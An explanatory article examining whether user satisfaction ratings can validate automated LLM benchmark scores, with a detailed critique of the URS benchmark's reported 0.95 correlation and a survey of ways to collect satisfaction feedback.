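# Can user satisfaction ratings validate automated LLM benchmark scores?

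## Benchmark scores, satisfaction ratings and validation

A large language model (LLM) is the program behind a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. It takes a request in ordinary language and writes an answer. Researchers and developers compare these models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of requests plus a procedure for scoring the answers, and a benchmark score is the number this procedure automatically gives a model. A satisfaction rating is a user's own report of how well the system served them, given as stars, a thumb up or down, or a survey answer.

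Developers sometimes compare benchmark scores with satisfaction ratings to find out whether users would notice the difference between a higher-scoring model and a lower-scoring one. If the two measures agree, developers take this as evidence that the benchmark measures something users care about. Whether that inference holds depends on what the ratings record and on which scores agree with which ratings.

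*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a survey of 388 chat users in late 2025, found no statistically detectable difference in satisfaction between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, although the three differ on benchmarks. This is weak evidence that users can't tell them apart. The comparison included only 237 of the respondents, of whom 59 used Claude and 58 used DeepSeek, so a modest difference could easily have been missed. Respondents were also rating whole products, including the interface and price, while a benchmark scores only answers.

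The benchmark may also test tasks that few users ask for. In the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?*, Justin Miller reports that reviewing a user's work was one of the two most common uses of AI in the data, and that no existing benchmark tested it. A model could get much better at exam questions without becoming more helpful to someone who wants comments on a draft.

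### Three kinds of automated score

The simplest way to score a benchmark is with an answer key. A question might read: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" The answer in the key is 22. A program takes the final number from the model's answer and checks whether it matches the key, and the benchmark score is the share of answers that match. GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, is scored this way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading research conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score and 40.7% used no other method.

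Code needs an executable test, because many different programs can solve the same problem. If the request is for a function that returns the median of a list, the scoring program runs the model's function on a few lists and checks the results. The list 3, 1, 2 should give 2. A function that doesn't sort the list first will return 1 and fail. The test checks only the outputs for those lists, so a slow or unreadable function can still get full marks.

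Neither method works for a request like "Write a polite message telling my landlord the heating has been off for two days." A benchmark can instead use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the first one's answer. The judge might give 6 out of 10 to a message that is courteous but leaves out the two days. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes URS (User Reported Scenarios), a benchmark built from requests that users had submitted. Its judge, GPT-4, received the request, the user's purpose, five criteria suited to that purpose, and a reference answer that counted as 8 out of 10, and then scored the new answer from 1 to 10. Other LLM judges compare two answers and pick the better one. Bean and colleagues found LLM judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Because judges make errors of their own,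 their scores need an outside check more than the other two kinds of score do.

### What a satisfaction rating records

Awan and colleagues asked for one rating per product, on a five-point scale from "extremely dissatisfied" to "extremely satisfied". A thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chat message is also a satisfaction rating, but it applies to only one answer. A person can give one answer a thumbs-down and still rate the product four out of five.

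ISO's usability standard, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines satisfaction as the extent to which a user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using a system meet that user's needs and expectations. Two people with the same need can therefore get the same answer and honestly rate it differently because they expected different things. The standard defines effectiveness separately, as the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Measuring effectiveness requires finding out what users got done, and a rating is at best an indirect sign of that.

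A preference vote differs from both because it records which of two answers to the same request a person thought was better. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects such votes by showing visitors the answers of two anonymous models. A vote for one answer doesn't show whether either was any good. Arena also lets visitors mark both answers as bad, but researchers can lose that information by excluding those votes. For example, when Han and Kim (2026) compared LLM judges with Arena voters in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, they kept only the votes that picked a winner.

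Suppose a user asks two assistants, A and B, for a week of cheap dinners. She prefers A's plan, so A wins the vote. She gives it three stars out of five because half the dishes need an oven, which she doesn't have. By Sunday she has cooked two of the seven dinners. The vote, the rating and the number of dinners cooked are all accurate, but someone who saw only one of them would get a different impression of how A did depending on which it was.

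### Validation against a criterion

Validating a score means gathering evidence that it measures what people take it to measure. This is difficult for benchmarks because people usually want them to measure something they can't observe directly, such as reasoning ability or helpfulness. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, call this a construct, and contrast it with a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook or the average rating that users gave last month.

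To validate a score against a criterion, researchers measure both and check whether one tracks the other. Measuring both at the same time and under the same conditions tests concurrent validity. Measuring the scores now and the ratings three months after launch tests predictive validity, which is closer to what a developer choosing a model to launch needs to know. Researchers call the measurement they treat as correct the ground truth.

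Success in one test doesn't make a benchmark valid for every purpose. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Their example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high GPQA score is decent evidence that a model can answer more questions of that kind. It is much weaker evidence that the model can reason in general, so a developer needs additional evidence to make that claim.

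Many benchmarks come with little evidence of validity. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the papers offered some, counting arguments about design as well as data. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that few if any benchmarks have been validated, so an established benchmark used to check a new one could itself be wrong. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and looked at which benchmarks ranked the models alike. In one analysis, sharing a scoring method (LLM judge or not) predicted similar rankings, but sharing a subject such as reasoning or refusal did not. Two benchmarks can therefore agree because they score in the same way, regardless of what they measure. User ratings are attractive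 as a criterion partly because they are collected independently of benchmarks and their scoring methods.

User ratings can still be wrong, even though they come from outside the benchmark. Salaudeen and colleagues list two faults that a criterion can have. Contamination means that something irrelevant influences it, as when users mark an assistant down for being slow but the benchmark was only meant to measure answer quality. Deficiency means that it leaves out something relevant. For example, a user who can't spot the error in a confident but wrong answer may well give it five stars. A benchmark that correctly fails this answer will then disagree with the rating, and a careless analyst will count that against the benchmark. An LLM judge that is misled by the same confident tone will agree with the rating and appear more valid than it is.

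Noise is another problem. A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result, and one person's click may not be reliable. Han and Kim had three LLM judges from different companies each pick a winner in 2,351 Arena comparisons. All three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have picked an answer that most readers would consider worse, but one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell which.

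### Intent and subjective intent

How far to trust a rating as ground truth also depends on the intent behind the request, meaning what the user wants from it, such as a fact, a solved problem, advice or entertainment. Two requests that people submitted to Wang and colleagues show how much intents can differ.

One user asked how long it takes to transfer 13.72GB at 10MB/s. The answer is 1,372 seconds, or just under 23 minutes. (Counting 1,024 megabytes to the gigabyte adds about half a minute.) This request is checkable because anyone can show that an answer is right or wrong without asking for the user's opinion. An answer of two hours would be wrong even if the user were delighted with it.

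Another user wanted a nice English name for a female cat whose Chinese name means roughly "Lazy Cutie". A program can check that the model suggested an English name, but the owner decides whether it is nice, and owners' tastes differ. This is a subjective intent, meaning that what counts as a good answer depends on the user's taste, values or situation. About a third of the cases in Wang and colleagues' study involved intents they treat as relatively subjective, namely advice, creative ideas and leisure.

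Satisfaction is the better criterion where automated scoring has the least evidence to use. The owner's reaction to the cat's name is most of the ground truth, and an LLM judge can only estimate it. A satisfaction rating is a poor substitute for the file transfer calculation, which anyone can do.

### Four meanings of "scores agree with satisfaction"

The claim that benchmark scores agree with user satisfaction can mean at least four things. These differ in the unit of comparison (what each data point represents) and support different decisions.

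| Claim | Each data point is | A decision it could support |
|---|---|---|
| The same intents do badly | an intent, averaged over models | what kind of request to work on next |
| The same models do well | a model, averaged over requests and users | which model to launch |
| The same conversations succeed | one conversation | which answers to inspect and repair |
| The same user is better served | one user's experience of several models | which model to recommend to that person |

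One of these can hold perfectly while another fails, as in the following invented results for two models on three intents, with benchmark scores out of 10 and satisfaction ratings out of 5.

| | Facts | Advice | Creative ideas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, model A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7.0 |
| Benchmark score, model B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Satisfaction, model A | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
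| Satisfaction, model B | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

Averaged across the two models, the benchmark scores for the three intents are 8.5, 6.5 and 4.5, and the satisfaction ratings are 4.4, 3.8 and 3.2. The two measures correlate perfectly across intents, with facts highest and creative ideas lowest on both. But on every intent, A has the higher benchmark score and B has the higher satisfaction rating. A developer who relied on the correlation to choose between the models would launch A, which satisfies users less.

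A judge and users can likewise agree about models but disagree about individual conversations. Suppose the judge passes eight of model A's ten conversations and six of model B's ten, and users are satisfied with eight of A's and six of B's. Both rank A above B, with identical totals. But the two conversations that the judge failed for A need not be the two that left users dissatisfied, and the same is true of B's four. In the worst case, every conversation that the judge failed had a satisfied user, and a team that repaired those answers would miss all the ones that left users dissatisfied.

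Han and Kim had five LLM judges decide 4,000 Arena comparisons between nine models and compared the results with users' votes, which record preferences, not satisfaction ratings. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked the models in nearly the same order as the voters, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. Its agreement with individual votes was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging explains much of the gap, because errors in opposite directions cancel when enough of them go into one model's total. They don't always cancel, and another judge, GPT-6 Luna, had a rank correlation of only 0.17.

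A benchmark can rank models correctly by average user satisfaction and still fail to predict which model an individual user will prefer. If 70 out of 100 users give model A five points and model B three, while the other 30 give A two points and B four, A has the higher average rating, 4.1 to 3.3. A benchmark that puts A first matches that order, but 30 users rate A two points lower than B.

It is harder to say how common such users are. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with one standard method of turning votes into rankings and 0.04 with another. They interpret this as strong evidence that people's preferences diverge. But users submitted an average of 59 requests each, and the data covered 20 models, so a typical user who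 encountered all 20 would have seen each about six times. Rankings based on so few votes would differ considerably between users even if everyone had the same preferences, and the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 on the same votes suggests that the result depends heavily on the ranking method.

Wang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between URS benchmark scores and user satisfaction. Each of the six data points is an intent, so the correlation is evidence that LLMs as a group do badly on the same kinds of request by both measures. Like the perfect correlation in the invented table, it doesn't show whether users would notice the difference between model A and model B.

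## The study that reported a 0.95 correlation

Wang and colleagues built URS to help people choose between assistants. They argued that scores for abilities such as reasoning or world knowledge don't show users which model suits their needs. The paper went through three versions between April and September 2024 and appeared that November at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. It won a Resource Award there, according to the project's page, *User-Centric Evaluation of LLMs*.

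All ten models in the study date from 2024 or earlier and their developers have since replaced them, so the ranking is out of date. Developers still use the method, in which LLM judges score answers to real requests and the scores are then checked for agreement with what users report.

### Collecting the requests

In February 2024 the group ran a questionnaire in English and Chinese through Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. 712 people from 23 countries submitted 1,846 requests they had made to chat assistants, and sorted them by intent. The group threw out responses from anyone who failed an attention check, and a third party reviewed the rest for quality, harmful content and personal information. The participants had used 15 services between them, but about 82% of the conversations they reported were with ChatGPT.

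Wang and colleagues treat every intent except advice, creative ideas and leisure as objective. The objective intents are solving professional problems, answering factual questions, and text work such as translating or editing. The paper swaps "subjective" and "objective" in places, so quotations from it need care. In one passage, traditional benchmarks concentrate on "subjective questions" and neglect the "objective portion" of users' needs. In another, the subjective intents score lower than "more subjective ones". It is clear from the numbers that Wang and colleagues meant the opposite in the first passage and "more objective ones" in the second.

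Users sometimes chose odd categories for their requests. One filed a question about the recommended daily intake of common supplements under creative ideas, so the judge had to score the answers partly for creativity. Alibaba's Qwen-max covered three supplements, compared with eight in the reference answer, and got 5 out of 10.

The group scored the models on 1,024 of the requests, although the paper's counts for the six intents add up to 1,030. Subjective intents make up 28% of the scored requests, slightly less than in the full collection. The paper's averages for each language imply that roughly four in five of the scored requests were in Chinese.

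### How the judge reached a score

GPT-4, which also acted as the judge, wrote the reference answers, and the group checked them by hand. Each reference answer counted as an 8 out of 10. To score another model's answer, the judge listed its shortcomings compared with the reference, rated it on each of the five criteria, and then gave it a final score, which a program extracted.

The instructions described each range of scores. An irrelevant, harmful or fundamentally incorrect answer should get 1 or 2, and an answer about as good as the reference should get 7 or 8. Only an answer that was significantly better than the reference could get 9 or 10. Because LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, the judge was also told that a longer answer isn't always better.

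Two of the five criteria, "Factuality" and "User Satisfaction", applied to all six intents. The other three varied by intent, and included completeness for factual questions, engagement for leisure, and fairness and responsibility for advice. The final score didn't have to be the average of the five scores. For professional problems, the judge was instructed to give the most weight to factual accuracy and meeting the user's needs.

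The table gives the results for three of the models and the average for all ten.

| Intent | Requests | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo | Deepseek-chat | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text work | 82 | 7.86 | 7.05 | 6.81 | 7.49 |
| Professional problems | 404 | 8.24 | 6.56 | 6.72 | 7.27 |
| Factual questions | 259 | 8.49 | 6.76 | 6.22 | 7.24 |
| Advice | 116 | 7.85 | 6.35 | 6.09 | 6.94 |
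| Creative ideas | 86 | 7.83 | 6.24 | 5.56 | 6.78 |
| Leisure | 83 | 7.65 | 5.75 | 4.93 | 6.49 |
| All | 1,024 | 8.15 | 6.53 | 6.29 | 7.14 |

GPT-4o came first overall and Deepseek-chat last. Scores are easier to compare within a row than across rows, because the judge used different criteria for different intents. The fixed reference score also makes rows harder to compare, because GPT-4's answer counted as 8 whether it was a correct unit conversion or a weak joke. A model whose jokes were equally weak should therefore also have scored about 8.

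The judge didn't follow this rule exactly. In the first version of the results, which is still on the *User-Centric Evaluation of LLMs* page, the group scored new answers from GPT-4 against references GPT-4 had written earlier. If the judge had followed the rule, the new answers would have averaged about 8 on every intent, but they averaged 8.68 on factual questions and 7.57 on leisure.

The judge may have marked down GPT-4's leisure answers because they were poor, despite the rule. But it may also have penalised answers for differing from the reference. Its first task was to list what the new answer lacked, and two good lists of TV series may not share a single title, whereas two good answers to "How many litres are in a gallon?" will be nearly identical. If the judge did penalise such differences, part of the low leisure average comes from the scoring procedure and would appear even if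 users were happy with the answers.

Something similar may have happened when the group tested GPT-4 with web search on 57 factual questions. GPT-4 scored 8.63 without search and 6.47 when it received Google's top five pages. Bad pages may have misled it. The judge may also have given higher scores to answers that resembled the reference, which GPT-4 had written without those pages.

### Comparing intents with a satisfaction survey

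For the first validation check, 420 participants rated their general satisfaction with LLM services on a five-point scale, once for each of six intents. The group averaged these ratings by intent, did the same with the ten models' benchmark scores, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of averages. A Pearson correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

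Wang and colleagues conclude that LLM services still needed to improve on advice, creative ideas and leisure. That is a reasonable guide to what developers should have worked on in 2024, because average user ratings and average judge scores were both lower in those areas.

The 0.95 correlation is imprecise because it is based on only six points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.99. Having 420 raters makes each of the six satisfaction averages more reliable but doesn't add points. The points also fall into two groups, with all three objective intents having higher benchmark averages than all three subjective ones. Giving each objective intent a 1 and each subjective intent a 0 produces a correlation of 0.89 with the benchmark averages in the table. A benchmark could therefore come close to 0.95 just by reflecting that assistants do worse on subjective requests.

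The URS scores show why a correlation across intents doesn't help in choosing a model. Eight of the ten models, including Deepseek-chat, scored higher on every objective intent than on any subjective one. Deepseek-chat's scores alone would therefore give much the same pattern across intents as GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o scored almost two points higher overall. Adding two points to all of Deepseek-chat's scores would not change their correlation with satisfaction.

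The survey and the benchmark also measured different experiences. Participants were recalling how well LLM services had generally served them, not rating the answers that the judge scored. Judging by the requests they submitted, most had ChatGPT in mind. GPT-4o, the top model in the final results, came out in May 2024, three months after the study, so no participant could have rated it.

For comparing intents, this mismatch probably matters less than it seems. GPT-3.5-turbo, which powered the free version of ChatGPT at the time, has the same order of scores across intents as the ten-model average, except that professional problems and factual questions are swapped. But the mismatch rules out comparing models, because the survey has no separate satisfaction figure for each of the ten.

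Language could matter too, because the benchmark averages mostly describe answers in Chinese, while the satisfaction averages come from an international group whose mix of languages may have been different. On leisure requests, nine of the models averaged 6.43 in Chinese and 7.23 in English. This leaves out Spark-3.5, because the paper prints the same row of scores for it in two tables that should differ. Leisure was the lowest-scoring intent in Chinese, but in English it scored above advice. Only about eight English leisure requests were scored, so these differences may be chance.

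### Comparing models with annotators' preferences

The second check did compare models. Five annotators judged 400 pairs of answers, following the method of Chatbot Arena. The group then used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings. It gives each LLM a strength, *s*, and assumes that A beats B with probability

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, A should win three out of four comparisons. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Those strengths correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.94.

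This is better evidence for the paper's original purpose, since each data point is a model. Someone who picks the model with the higher URS score can expect these annotators to prefer its answers, at least when the gap is large. It is weaker evidence when the gap is small. Moonshot-v1-8k scored 7.35, GLM-4 7.33 and ERNIE-Bot-4 7.31, and the correlation would hardly change if their true order were reversed. If the group spread the comparisons evenly over all ten models, each model appeared in only about 80 pairs, which is too few to separate models this close.

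The annotators also hadn't made the requests themselves. An annotator can still judge an answer to the file transfer calculation, but can't know which name the cat's owner would like.

The paper's abstract presents both correlations as agreement with "human preference", which makes them easy to confuse. The 0.95 correlation is between scores and user satisfaction, which the survey found varied with the kind of request, while the 0.94 correlation is between scores and annotators' preferences between models. Together, they don't show that users are more satisfied with better models. To show that, the group would have needed satisfaction ratings for at least several of the models, ideally from people using them for similar requests.

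### "User Satisfaction" as one of the judge's criteria

The judge scored every answer for "User Satisfaction", and the group then validated the final scores against user satisfaction. This overlap is a more limited problem than circularity.

The judge never saw the survey results. The paper defines the criterion, called "meeting user needs" in the Chinese version of the instructions, as whether the response addresses the user's question and needs with a comprehensive and appropriate answer. An LLM can estimate this incorrectly, so its agreement with users wasn't guaranteed.

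The URS score already includes the judge's guess about whether the user's needs were met, so its agreement with satisfaction is evidence about how good that guess is. The agreement can't show that accuracy, clarity or any of the other criteria matters to users. If a benchmark scored only factual accuracy and its scores rose and fell with satisfaction, that would be some evidence that accuracy matters to users.

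GPT-4, the judge, had access to the intent behind each request before it scored the answer. If it had learned from its training text that people find chatbots unfunny, it could have given leisure answers lower scores without assessing them carefully, and its averages would still have matched the survey. A comparison between intents can't detect this, because a judge that lowered its scores for all leisure answers, regardless of quality, would do well on it.

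A useful test would be to repeat the comparison without the "User Satisfaction" criterion. The judge's output includes a score for each criterion, so the remaining four can be averaged without collecting new data. This wouldn't remove the overlap completely, since a judge that gives an answer a high satisfaction score may also score its clarity more generously.

In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid much of the problem by taking the criteria from users' own follow-up messages. The judge then only has to decide whether an answer meets them.

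### How the authors tested the judge

Wang and colleagues expected readers to object that GPT-4 would favour answers like its own. To test this, they rescored the top two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 200 random requests, using different judges and reference answers. When GPT-4 wrote the references, GPT-4o scored higher with either GPT-4 or Claude as the judge. When Claude wrote them, the two models scored about the same. GPT-4o also scored higher when Qwen-max both wrote the references and judged the answers.

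The paper concludes that any bias towards GPT-4 didn't change the ranking. This is fairly convincing for first place, particularly because Qwen-max had no obvious reason to favour GPT-4o over Claude. The size of the lead is less certain, because GPT-4o's 0.65-point advantage over Claude 3 Opus in the main results largely disappeared when Claude wrote the references. The test also didn't cover the eight lower-ranked models.

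An appendix reports results for other combinations of judges and references. With GPT-4's references, the three models tested ranked in the same order whichever model was the judge. But when Qwen-max or GLM-4 wrote the references and also judged the answers, it strongly favoured its own answers. Researchers have found this bias in other LLM judges too. In the main benchmark, GPT-4 did both.

The group also checked whether each judge kept to the scale. One model answered the same request twice, the first answer became the reference with a value of 8, and the judge scored the second. A well-calibrated judge should average about 8, and GPT-4 came closer to this than Qwen-max or GLM-4. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. GPT-4's early scores averaged 8.16 overall, with 8.68 on factual questions and 7.57 on leisure. The errors on individual intents are the ones that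 matter for the 0.95 correlation.

These checks all concern the ranking of models or the judge's average score. None repeats the comparison with the satisfaction survey using another judge's scores, so the 0.95 correlation may depend on how GPT-4 in particular scores different intents.

The paper acknowledges several other limitations. Prolific's participants aren't a random sample of LLM users, and a larger survey and more pairwise judgements would make the evidence more persuasive. Satisfaction is also only one aspect of performance, alongside others such as effectiveness and efficiency.

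Another limitation they raise is that URS scores only one reply to each request. This affects the validation directly, because the survey respondents presumably rated their satisfaction with whole conversations. If a user asks for a gift idea and the model asks about the budget, the judge may treat this as a failure, even though the user could get an excellent suggestion a minute later. The benchmark could therefore underrate a model on advice, where clarifying questions are often sensible.

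### The same dataset, one conversation at a time

The URS participants also rated individual conversations, which makes a stricter test possible. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automatic evaluators could predict the rating a user gave a particular conversation. The paper shares two authors with the URS study, Weizhi Ma and Min Zhang, but its first author is a different Wang. The best evaluator's predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.28, and those of a simpler version at 0.24.

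The 0.28 and 0.95 correlations aren't directly comparable, so the lower one doesn't show that the original benchmark failed. The 2026 study used a different judging method instead of rerunning the URS judge. Individual ratings are also much noisier than averages over hundreds of people, and no evaluator can predict the random part of a rating. Wang, Guo and colleagues point out that URS has no detailed user profiles, and that a single rating has to cover everything that happened in a conversation.

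The judge may have been part of the problem. On a newer set of conversations, in which users rated each answer, the same study found that replacing the small model Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.42. Both judges had a summary of how the user had rated earlier conversations. Judges without information about the user reached only 0.13 to 0.21 in the main test on that dataset.

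Even so, the original study never tested whether an LLM judge can identify dissatisfied users, so a developer who used one for that purpose would be relying on more than the 0.95 correlation showed. At a correlation of 0.28, the evaluator's scores account for about 8% of the variation in users' ratings. A team that reviewed only its lowest-scoring conversations would find some unhappy users and miss many others.

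## Collecting satisfaction ratings from users

In the URS studies, people who rated LLM services in general, voted between two answers or rated a single conversation were answering different questions.

Developers have six main instruments for measuring user satisfaction. Five collect explicit feedback, which users give on purpose. The sixth uses implicit feedback, which developers infer from users' behavior.

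| Instrument | The question the user is really answering | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled survey rating | How do I feel about this product, going by what I remember? | Recruiting, paying and screening participants |
| Usability questionnaire | Is this software easy to use, and does it do what I need? | The same, plus more questions per participant |
| Thumb on one answer | Did this answer please or annoy me enough to click? | Almost nothing per click, but clicks are rare |
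| Stars after a task | How well did that piece of work go? | An interruption after every task |
| Preference vote | Which of these two answers do I like better? | A second answer to each request, and time to read both |
| Behaviour | None, because the developer guesses from the user's next action | Access to private conversations, and checks on the guesses |

### Surveys and usability questionnaires

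A rating given from memory reduces weeks of use to one number, and users may not remember which product or model version gave which answer. More than 80% of the people Awan and colleagues surveyed used at least two chat platforms.

Large surveys disagree about which product satisfies users most. *AI Platforms* (2026), from the American customer satisfaction index ACSI, gives Gemini a score of 76 in March 2026, ahead of Copilot on 74 and Claude and ChatGPT on 73. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports a YouGov survey from March to July 2026 in which Claude came first, with a net score of 56.2 to Gemini's 46.5. The two surveys use different scales, and YouGov included former users, some of whom presumably left because they were unhappy. Developers could cite one of these surveys as validation whether their benchmark ranks Gemini above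 Claude or below it.

Usability questionnaires have standard wording, so researchers can compare a chat assistant with hundreds of other products. Lewis and Sauro, of the user research firm MeasuringU, used three of them with 153 US users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)*.

- The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten items and gives a score from 0 to 100. The average for more than 500 products is 68.
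- The UX-Lite has two statements to rate: "This product is easy to use" and "This product's features meet my needs".
- The Net Promoter Score (NPS) comes from asking how likely users are to recommend the product, from 0 to 10. It is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less.

Of these, the statement about meeting needs comes closest to what a benchmark measures. A chat window can be easy to use and still deliver poor answers, and Lewis and Sauro found that users rated all three products higher for ease than for usefulness. *Linking User Experience and Business Outcomes* (Werning, Escalona and Hinderks, 2025) found that perceived usefulness predicted both satisfaction and NPS among 146 chatbot users. This supports using the statement about needs, but the same people rated usefulness, satisfaction and NPS, so a generally positive respondent would give higher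 ratings on all three.

MeasuringU repeated its study in May 2026 with 420 US users and included Grok. According to Scott's summary in *You Finally Have a Yardstick for AI Chat*, scores for ease and usefulness ranged from 77.8 for Grok to 83.3 for ChatGPT, and the four products' SUS scores were within 3.1 points of each other. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The products differed more on NPS, where Claude scored 28 and ChatGPT scored 7. Both scores were down from a year earlier, when Claude had 43 and ChatGPT had 39, and Claude's lead grew because ChatGPT's score fell further. If the 420 users were split about evenly among the products, the margin of error on a gap between two of them would be roughly 20 points, which makes the 21-point gap borderline.

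Even a real gap in NPS between chatbots may not come from the quality of their answers. Scott reports that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok complained mainly about accuracy, while Claude's users complained about usage limits and misread prompts.

The products also attract different people. Lewis and Sauro found that ChatGPT's users averaged 4.7 on a ten-item checklist of technical activities, compared with 5.8 for Gemini's users and 7.0 for Claude's. More technical users might write clearer requests and get better answers, or they might expect more and rate the same answer lower. A survey in which people rate the product they already use can't separate these effects from the quality of the model.

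### Rating one answer or one task

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is closer than a survey to what a benchmark measures, but it doesn't give the user's reason. A thumbs-down on a recipe could mean that the oven temperature was wrong or that the user dislikes coriander. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese assistant's conversation logs, describes the click as an immediate reaction made without much deliberation. Most users don't click at all, and only 0.16% of the sessions sampled in the study contained a thumbs-down.

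Asking users for a star rating after a task gives them something more definite to judge. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) did this in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* with OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and runs code. Whenever the agent stopped working, the chat window displayed a prompt to rate the agent's performance out of five stars. If a session had several ratings, the researchers averaged them.

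Users who are asked for a rating immediately may not know yet whether the work is any good. Code that looks finished can fail the next day. Chen and colleagues found that satisfaction correlated at only 0.12 with whether the agent pushed its code to a repository, a common last step in programming. Pushing is an imperfect sign of success, since some tasks don't require it. The low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the star ratings were wrong, but it does mean that neither measure can replace the other.

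### Who rates, and what silence means

Voluntary ratings come only from users who choose to give them. The average is still accurate if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, but it can be very inaccurate otherwise.

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations. In 8,000 of them the user is satisfied and would give 4.5 stars on average, and in the other 2,000 the user is dissatisfied and would give 2. The true average is 4.0.

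| Who rates | Ratings from satisfied users | Ratings from dissatisfied users | Share satisfied | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 4.00 |
| 4% of each group | 320 | 80 | 80% | 4.00 |
| 2% of satisfied, 6% of dissatisfied | 160 | 120 | 57% | 3.43 |
| 6% of satisfied, 2% of dissatisfied | 480 | 40 | 92% | 4.31 |

The same assistant can therefore average 3.43 or 4.31 depending on who bothers to rate it. The general rule is

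odds of satisfaction among raters = true odds × (rating rate of satisfied users / rating rate of dissatisfied users).

In the third row, the true odds are 4 to 1 and the ratio of rates is 1 to 3, so the odds among raters are 4 to 3, or 57%. Collecting ratings in the same way from a hundred times as many conversations would still give the wrong number, 3.43, with a narrower margin of error.

Comparisons between models are safer as long as the rating rates are the same for each model. Call this assistant A, and suppose that assistant B satisfies only 7,500 users out of 10,000. If 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users rate each assistant, 57% of A's raters and 50% of B's are satisfied, so the ratings rank the two correctly. But suppose B ends its answers by asking whether they helped, which raises the rate among its satisfied users to 3%. B now gets 225 ratings from satisfied users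 and 150 from dissatisfied ones, so 60% of its raters are satisfied and it appears to be the better assistant.

A missing rating is, on its own, very little evidence of whether a user was satisfied. In the third row of the table, 9,720 users didn't rate. The true share of satisfied users would be 1.6% if they were all dissatisfied and 98.8% if they were all satisfied. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out takes information about the users who didn't rate.

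Users rated about 5% of sessions in OpenHands. Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on 15 features, including the user's tone and the agent's mistakes. Users who rated had sent noticeably more messages, but the other differences were small. The researchers conclude that users who left no rating probably ran into similar problems.

This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the features only weakly predict satisfaction. Predictions from the best model that Chen and colleagues trained on them had a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings, so two groups could match on all 15 features and still differ in satisfaction.

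The same limitation applies to filling in missing ratings. Chen and colleagues used their model to predict ratings for unrated sessions, then used the rated ones to correct the predictions' average error. This narrowed their confidence intervals by about 40%. But the correction is only valid if rated and unrated sessions come from the same distribution, which may not be true when users choose which sessions to rate.

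A more direct remedy is to pick conversations at random and try hard to get a rating in each, for example by offering a small payment. If 60% of users respond, the 40% who don't can still distort the result, but far less than if 97% didn't respond. Developers should also publish the response rate for each model and intent, because average ratings may not be comparable when response rates differ.

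### Inferring satisfaction from behaviour

Conversation logs provide implicit feedback without the need to ask users for ratings, because users often complain, correct the model or try again after an unsatisfactory answer.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied user feedback in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to test models, and WildChat comes from a free chat service that people used for everyday tasks. The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled each user message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or no feedback. The negative kinds were rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing.

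Feedback was very common by this definition, though praise was rare. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message on, it appeared in 24 of 25 messages in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat.

Those last figures suggest that the definition is too broad to measure dissatisfaction. If almost every later message counts as feedback, and most feedback counts as negative, a long conversation will look like repeated failures. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot. That request could mean that the plot disappointed the user or that it was good enough to be worth finishing.

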